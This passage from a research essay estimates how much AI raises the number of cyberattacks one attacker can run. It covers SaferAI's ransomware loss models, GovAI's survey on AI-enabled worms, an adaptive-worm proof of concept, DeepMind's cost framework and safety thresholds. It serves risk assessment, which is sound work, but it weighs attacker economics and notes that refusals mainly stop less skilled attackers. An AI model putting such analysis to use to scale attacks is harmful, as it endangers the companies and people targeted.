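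Other things that affect attacks and losses changed at the same time. Police can shut down a gang, and better defences can stop its attacks. SANS reports that criminals were selling access to a typical victim for about $671 in 2025 and that prices were falling. A gang that buys access can attack more companies without using AI. AI might have lowered the price by helping other criminals break in, but the fall could have other causes.

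Even a large throughput gain could go unnoticed in these totals. If 5% of attackers adopt AI and each makes 3.6 times as many attempts, as the patient attacker does, the total rises by only 13%. The FBI's count of data breach complaints changed by more than that in both 2024 and 2025. A flat or falling total doesn't rule out a gain, since the total might have been lower without AI.

### Following the same attackers over time

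The best way to isolate the throughput gain would be to count each identified attacker's attempts before and after they started using AI, and compare the change with that of similar attackers who didn't adopt it. If adopters went from 20 attempts a year to 50 while the others went from 20 to 30, adopters' attempts grew 2.5-fold and the others' grew 1.5-fold. The gain from AI would then be about 1.7-fold (2.5 divided by 1.5).

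The groups would have to be comparable to begin with. A gang that is already expanding may adopt AI because it has too much work, and it would have made more attempts anyway. Researchers would also need to know how many people each gang had. They would have to count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because otherwise a better success rate would look like more attempts.

Existing records usually lack some of the data needed to compare attacks before and after attackers started using AI. Leak sites go back years but omit failed attempts. An AI agent's logs include failures but start only when the attacker begins using the agent. For example, the log that Unit 42 recovered from the failed Langflow attack doesn't record how many targets the same person previously attacked by hand.

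A large network of decoys could help fill the gap. It would record failed attempts, and investigators could sometimes recognise a returning attacker by their servers or tools. Decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues might then reveal when that attacker switched to an AI agent. But if the agent were better than the attacker at recognising decoys, the network would record fewer attacks after the switch, even if the attacker was attacking more real companies.

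## Expert estimates, risk models and capability thresholds

Nobody has yet followed the same attackers before and after they adopted AI, so anyone who needs a figure for the throughput gain has to estimate it. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI made one of the first attempts in December 2025. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and calculated the expected loss per year for each:

expected loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

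They estimated these factors for attackers with no useful AI, with the AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. The number of attempts per actor was not the factor that changed most in any of the nine scenarios. If these estimates are right, then in every scenario an increase in the number of attackers, their chance of success or the losses per attack matters more than the extra attempts that AI allows each attacker to make.

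### One ransomware gang's year

In the scenario that SaferAI describes most fully, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through flaws in internet-facing websites and devices, copies each company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

Murray and colleagues first used working hours to estimate how many attempts such a gang could make without AI. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day of one person's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. That averages 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. If six of the ten members work on attacks, they could make six attempts a week. The researchers halved this to three a week, or about 150 a year, because members have to wait for one another and a small gang would struggle to manage so many attacks.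 A separate estimate from past ransomware attacks came to 350 a year, and they settled on 200 as the most likely number.

An attack succeeds only if every step works. The researchers estimated a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running the malware and a 70% chance of gaining administrator privileges. Together with the remaining steps, these estimates give an overall success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year and cause about $800,000 of harm per success would cause losses of about $102 million a year.

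The researchers checked whether this was realistic. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all ransomware attackers earned as much per person, the total would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis first reported for 2024.

### From benchmark scores to numbers of attempts

No benchmark measures how many companies a gang can attack in a year, so the researchers asked experts to relate benchmark results to real attacks. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies had paid people to report. For each factor, an expert estimated what its value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve all the tasks up to a certain difficulty.

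Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty.

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five kinds of specialist, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for that scenario, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The researchers thought there was about a 90% chance that the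 true value lay between those two figures.

| | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this type | 10 (1–40) | 12.0 (3.7–58) | 17.7 (5.1–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |

(The figures without AI come from the researchers' own research and a human reviewer.)

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picked a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The results show how likely each level of loss is. With the AI of late 2025, the 5th percentile of annual losses in the ransomware scenario was about $9 million and the 95th was about $1.7 billion, nearly 200 times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparisons between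 factors and scenarios can help set priorities.

### Which attacks became more common

SaferAI calculates volume uplift for each scenario as

volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) / (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

The most likely values in the table give a volume uplift of about 1.3 with the AI of late 2025 and 2.2 with the hypothetical AI. These figures are rough because the researchers compared averages over the whole range rather than the most likely values.

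The next table lists the nine scenarios and what stood out in each with the AI of late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Largest rise in expected loss, and one of the two largest in number of attacks |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords | The other of the two largest rises in number of attacks, with no rise in success rate |
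| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Stealing logins to sell | Expected loss rose |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic | Expected loss rose |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware at small companies | Expected loss rose |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware at large companies | Expected loss fell |
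| A leading state-level hacking unit | Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity company | Expected loss rose |
| A leading state-level hacking unit | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Expected loss rose |
| The top hacking unit of a leading state | Spying on a weapons maker | Number of attacks, success rate and expected loss all fell |

Data theft with bought passwords looks most like the patient attacker case, since attacks increase but the success rate doesn't. But attempts per actor were not the main driver here either, so many of the extra attacks probably came from new attackers.

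It seems odd that AI would make spies attack less. The simulated experts thought that current tools would get in the way of highly skilled hackers and sometimes mislead them. Part of the fall, however, comes from how the researchers calculated averages. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they used a distribution with the average

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An average estimate can fall even when the expert expects AI to increase the number. For example, if the estimate without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the average is 13.5, because the high values pull it up. If a simulated expert then says that with AI the number is most likely 11 and lies between 6 and 16, the average is 11, almost a fifth lower. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges like this. The result for spying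 is therefore weak evidence that AI gives skilled, patient attackers no throughput gain.

The researchers compared the factors by the logarithm of each one's growth. This suits factors that are multiplied together, because one that quadruples then counts twice as much as one that doubles. In the first table, attempts per gang account for about 28% of the growth in the number of attacks at both levels of AI, and the number of gangs accounts for the other 72%. The smaller factor can still have a large effect. If the number of gangs tripled and each gang made 2.5 times as many attempts, the growth in gangs would be the larger factor, but the extra attempts would mean 7.5 times as many attacks instead of three times as many.

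### Would a faster gang attack more often?

The human experts thought that finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them took up most of a gang's time, and that AI could drastically reduce that time. The simulated experts added that every member could do technical work with AI's help, so a gang could run several operations at once. AI could also do much of the research on potential victims.

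Some human experts doubted that gangs would want to carry out many more attacks, since that might be too risky. The simulated experts' responses also listed the risk of detection, along with the need for more servers, the need for people to check the AI's output, and the work of managing the AI tools, which would take up some of the time saved. Their responses differed more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. For the most capable AI, some responses gave the most weight to faster technical work, while others gave the most weight to these limits.

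Most of these objections are about what would limit the gang once AI has saved it time. By SaferAI's method, a gang that needed only 28% as much time per attempt could make more than 500 attempts a year instead of 150. The simulated experts' figure of 215, up from 200, therefore implies that AI saves very little time overall or that something other than working hours limits the gang.

Fear of arrest may limit gangs less than it seems. Suppose each attempt carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that the police catch the gang. A gang that makes 200 attempts a year has an 18% chance of arrest that year, and one that makes 700 has a 50% chance, but both can expect to make about 1,000 attempts before an arrest. Working faster brings in the same income sooner, which many criminals would prefer. A gang would have more reason to slow down if a burst of attacks led the police to make it a priority, because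 the risk per attempt would then rise.

### How much weight the finding can bear

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts, were often lower, by up to 70%. If the simulated figure of 215 attempts were 70% too low, the correct one would be about 717, or 3.6 times the number without AI. That is the largest gap the researchers report, so it would be wrong to apply it to every estimate. But it is large enough to rank the number of attempts above the success rate. The number of actors and the harm per success are also quantities, so correcting for the bias could raise them too.

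The human experts also found some of these questions difficult. One gave a value that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and they disagreed even more when the question involved a more capable AI.

The figures labelled "AI of late 2025" rely partly on older models. Murray and colleagues based the number of attempts on BountyBench, where the best published result was from OpenAI's o3, which found 12.5% of the flaws. The benchmark's public rankings included no newer models, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably made them underestimate AI's effect. For Cybench, they used the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks. The estimates for a hypothetical AI that solves both benchmarks partly address this limitation, because attempts per actor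 did not rank first at that level either. But the simulated experts had to predict how criminals would use such an AI before the campaigns of 2026 provided any examples.

Those campaigns are most relevant to the assumptions about servers and human checking. One attacker sent agents to more than 1,200 online shops in three weeks, while SaferAI's ten-person gang makes about four attempts a week. The attempts are not equivalent, because the gang has to take over a network, disable backups and negotiate a ransom, while the shop attacker wanted only access to payment systems. Still, the comparison suggests that one person with a limited goal can make more than a few attempts a week despite the need for servers and checking. The assumption about exposure has held up better, since investigators discovered the shop campaign through control panels that were open to anyone online.

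Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. A provider that refuses requests or closes accounts would lower the number of attempts. The researchers hold companies' defences constant because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions could make the estimated losses too high.

### When attackers respond to profit

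One critic of the models objected that AI's effect on the number of attacks is not linear. Many more people will attempt an attack if it becomes very profitable, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more and the easiest targets will run out. Multiplying separate estimates leaves out both reactions.

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate can underestimate successful attacks when the two rise together. For example, suppose an attack is equally likely to turn out unprofitable or profitable. If it is unprofitable, attackers make 100 attempts and 2% succeed. If it is profitable, they make 400 attempts and 10% succeed. Multiplying the averages (250 attempts at 6%) gives 15 successes, but the two cases give 2 and 40, an average of 21. Ignoring defenders' reactions can cause an overestimate. If 400 attempts led companies to improve their defences until only 3%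 succeeded, the two cases would give 2 and 12 successes, an average of 7. Multiplying the new averages (250 attempts at 2.5%) would give 6.25, while a forecaster who ignored the companies' reaction would still expect 21.

SaferAI's researchers agreed that these reactions exist and said the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static. The researchers could link the factors with copulas, functions that describe how uncertain quantities rise and fall together. But experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the results worse.

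The critic preferred to ask experts directly how much damage a given AI model would cause in a year, so that the experts could account for these reactions themselves. Experts who agree on every narrow question can still disagree about the total, and the critic argued that a fixed formula hides that disagreement. The researchers replied that people who answer a broad question may each have a different attack in mind. The researchers hoped to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones.

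A broad estimate of damage would not isolate the throughput gain. If an expert said that losses would triple, they might expect three times as many attackers or the same attackers working three times as fast. An assessor could ask for the total and then ask what the expert thinks drives it.

### One release, many victims

SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. A worm's operator spends almost no time on each victim, so one release can reach huge numbers of machines. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimated how much AI could increase the damage from worms.

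Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya, another worm released in 2017, about $10 billion. Both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both attacks came within two months of a group called the Shadow Brokers publishing those exploits that April. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hard part is developing what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive remote control over a machine, and works against widely used software.

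Between July 2025 and January 2026, they and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, with 17 to 21 respondents in each wave. The survey compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. It told respondents to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

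Respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled with the better AI. Their median estimate of expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model that multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage. They used it to estimate that the first major worm would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of damage a year. They treat all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Respondents disagreed especially about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

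The number of machines a worm infects depends very little on how many hours the attacker works. If an attacker spends 480 hours on a worm that infects 100,000 machines, each machine takes about 17 seconds of work. The number of victims depends on how many machines have the flaw, so halving the 480 hours would not double it. The attacker could use the saved time to develop another worm, but one that used the same flaw would reach few new machines. The survey asked what would happen if more people could develop an elite exploit, so it doesn't estimate the throughput gain for someone who already could.

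The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, since models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. They don't think AI has met their threshold yet, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it.

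Worms may also stop depending on a single exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents a proof of concept for a worm that uses AI to work out a separate attack for each target. An ordinary worm can infect only machines with the flaws its author prepared for, so one software update can protect everyone. An adaptive worm could try a different attack. It would need computing power for each victim, which might slow it down, but no more of the attacker's time. If such worms work against defended networks, a lack of elite exploits will limit attackers less than was assumed in the survey.

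### Finding the expensive steps

SaferAI and GovAI estimate harm. Google DeepMind's March 2025 framework covers the resources each step of an attack takes, which is closer to measuring saved time. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it could ease steps that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for most attackers. Finding an unknown flaw, for example, can take an expert months.

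The researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence team, and chose seven representative types of attack. For each type, they identified the steps that cost attackers the most. An assessor would then track how much each new AI model lowers the cost of these attacks, which the researchers compare to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

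According to Murray and colleagues' paper on risk modelling, DeepMind counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack. By Amdahl's law, removing a step that takes exactly 10% of the attacker's hours raises throughput by only 11%, so such a bottleneck may not be what limits the number of attacks. An assessor would also have to repeat the analysis as AI improves. Suppose an attempt takes 100 hours, of which 6 are spent negotiating a ransom. Negotiation falls below the 10% threshold, and speeding it up would barely help. If AI makes the other 94 hours of work ten times faster, the attempt takes 15.4 hours and negotiation makes up 39% of it.

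DeepMind's researchers then wrote 50 challenges covering different steps. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 hardest, and succeeded in 16% of all runs. That model is now far behind the best ones, so its score is a poor guide to present risk, but assessors can still use the method. The researchers also noted that most tests focus on finding and exploiting flaws rather than on steps such as avoiding detection. An assessor who considers only the tested steps will overestimate the throughput gain if AI doesn't speed up the others, and may underestimate it if AI does.

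SaferAI's researchers chose to estimate each step's likelihood of success rather than its cost, because they think likelihood applies to more kinds of risk. But if AI cuts a step from 50 hours to 5 for a patient attacker and doesn't change how often it works, the step's cost falls by 90%. SaferAI's models can reflect this saving only through the estimate of attempts per year, which experts found harder to make than the estimate of likelihood.

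### Thresholds for the scale of attacks

Most developers' thresholds don't cover a model that only saves time for skilled attackers. OpenAI's "High" level might, because it covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

That phrase is imprecise in several ways. A model that cuts an attempt from 100 hours to 28 has greatly reduced the bottleneck of working time but has not removed it. If the attacker then runs out of money, money has replaced working time as the bottleneck, and the number of attacks may have risen a lot or only slightly. The phrase also contains no number, so two assessors could agree that a model makes an attacker 3.6 times as productive and disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

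GovAI's threshold for elite exploits is more precise because it specifies the attackers' skill, the share who succeed and the time they have. A threshold for throughput could take the same form. For example, it could apply when AI lets experienced attackers complete at least three times as many attempts in a month against companies of a stated kind, with no fall in their success rate. This would cover patient attackers, whom a test of whether people can develop an exploit at all would miss.

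SaferAI would rather set thresholds by expected harm. Murray and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. The equivalent for AI might be a limit on expected damage per year, which would automatically account for throughput. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, if every gang made 3.6 times as many attempts and nothing else changed, the expected loss would rise from $102 million to about $370 million.

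A limit on total harm would also count many small attacks. At about $800,000 each, 1,250 ransomware attacks cause $1 billion of damage, although no single one is a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti note that developers design these frameworks for especially severe risks. A company could reasonably decide that a thousand ordinary thefts belong under its other policies. It would then need a separate threshold for how many thefts trigger a response, and few companies have published one.

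Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so a developer that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that kept the estimate just under a harm threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to object if the range were as wide as SaferAI's. Hours per attempt are much easier to check. A developer could use measured hours to decide when to look more closely, then estimate harm to decide what to do.

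Halstead and Righetti also asked what safeguards would achieve. The median respondent thought that refusals and restricted access would reduce the risk from worms compared with an unrestricted release, as would giving defenders the model four months early. Respondents expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers. If that also applies to other attacks, refusals would do less to prevent experienced attackers from using AI to run more attacks.

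### What an assessor should record

Most of these estimates would improve if people testing AI models reported more than a success rate. An assessor needs at least the quantities in this table to estimate how many attacks one person could run.

| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| Supervision time | Human hours per attempt, including instructions, checking and failed attempts, and how skilled the person is |
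| Duration | Time from start to finish, separately for successes and failures |
| Cost | Computing, servers and tools per attempt, whether or not it succeeds |
| Concurrency | How many attempts one person can run at once before agents start waiting or errors go unnoticed |
| Success over varied targets | Results on many different networks, some of them with active defenders |

Suppose an attacker has 2,000 working hours a year, $60,000, ten agents that can each handle one attempt at a time, and plenty of targets. The attacker can choose between two AI models:

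| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Supervision time per attempt | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Duration | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $100 |
| Most attempts in a year | 200 (limited by working hours) | 600 (limited by money) |
| Expected successes | 80 | 180 |

The attacker can expect more than twice as many successes with model B as with model A, because model B needs much less supervision. Model A is faster and cheaper, and it looks more dangerous in a test that reports only success rates.

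The assessor would have to measure how much supervision each attempt needs when several are running at once. If an attacker makes 600 attempts a year and each runs for 40 hours, Little's law gives an average of 2.7 under way at any moment, day and night. An operator who needs two hours to supervise one attempt alone may need three when switching between several. At three hours each, the operator would still have time for 667 attempts, so money would remain the limit. At five hours each, the attacker could make only 400 attempts and expect 120 successes.

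The 30% success rate also has to be measured across a range of networks. One run on each of thirty networks would give a better estimate than thirty runs on one network. The assessor could then repeat the test on a few of the networks where the model failed, to see whether a second attempt is worth an attacker's time.
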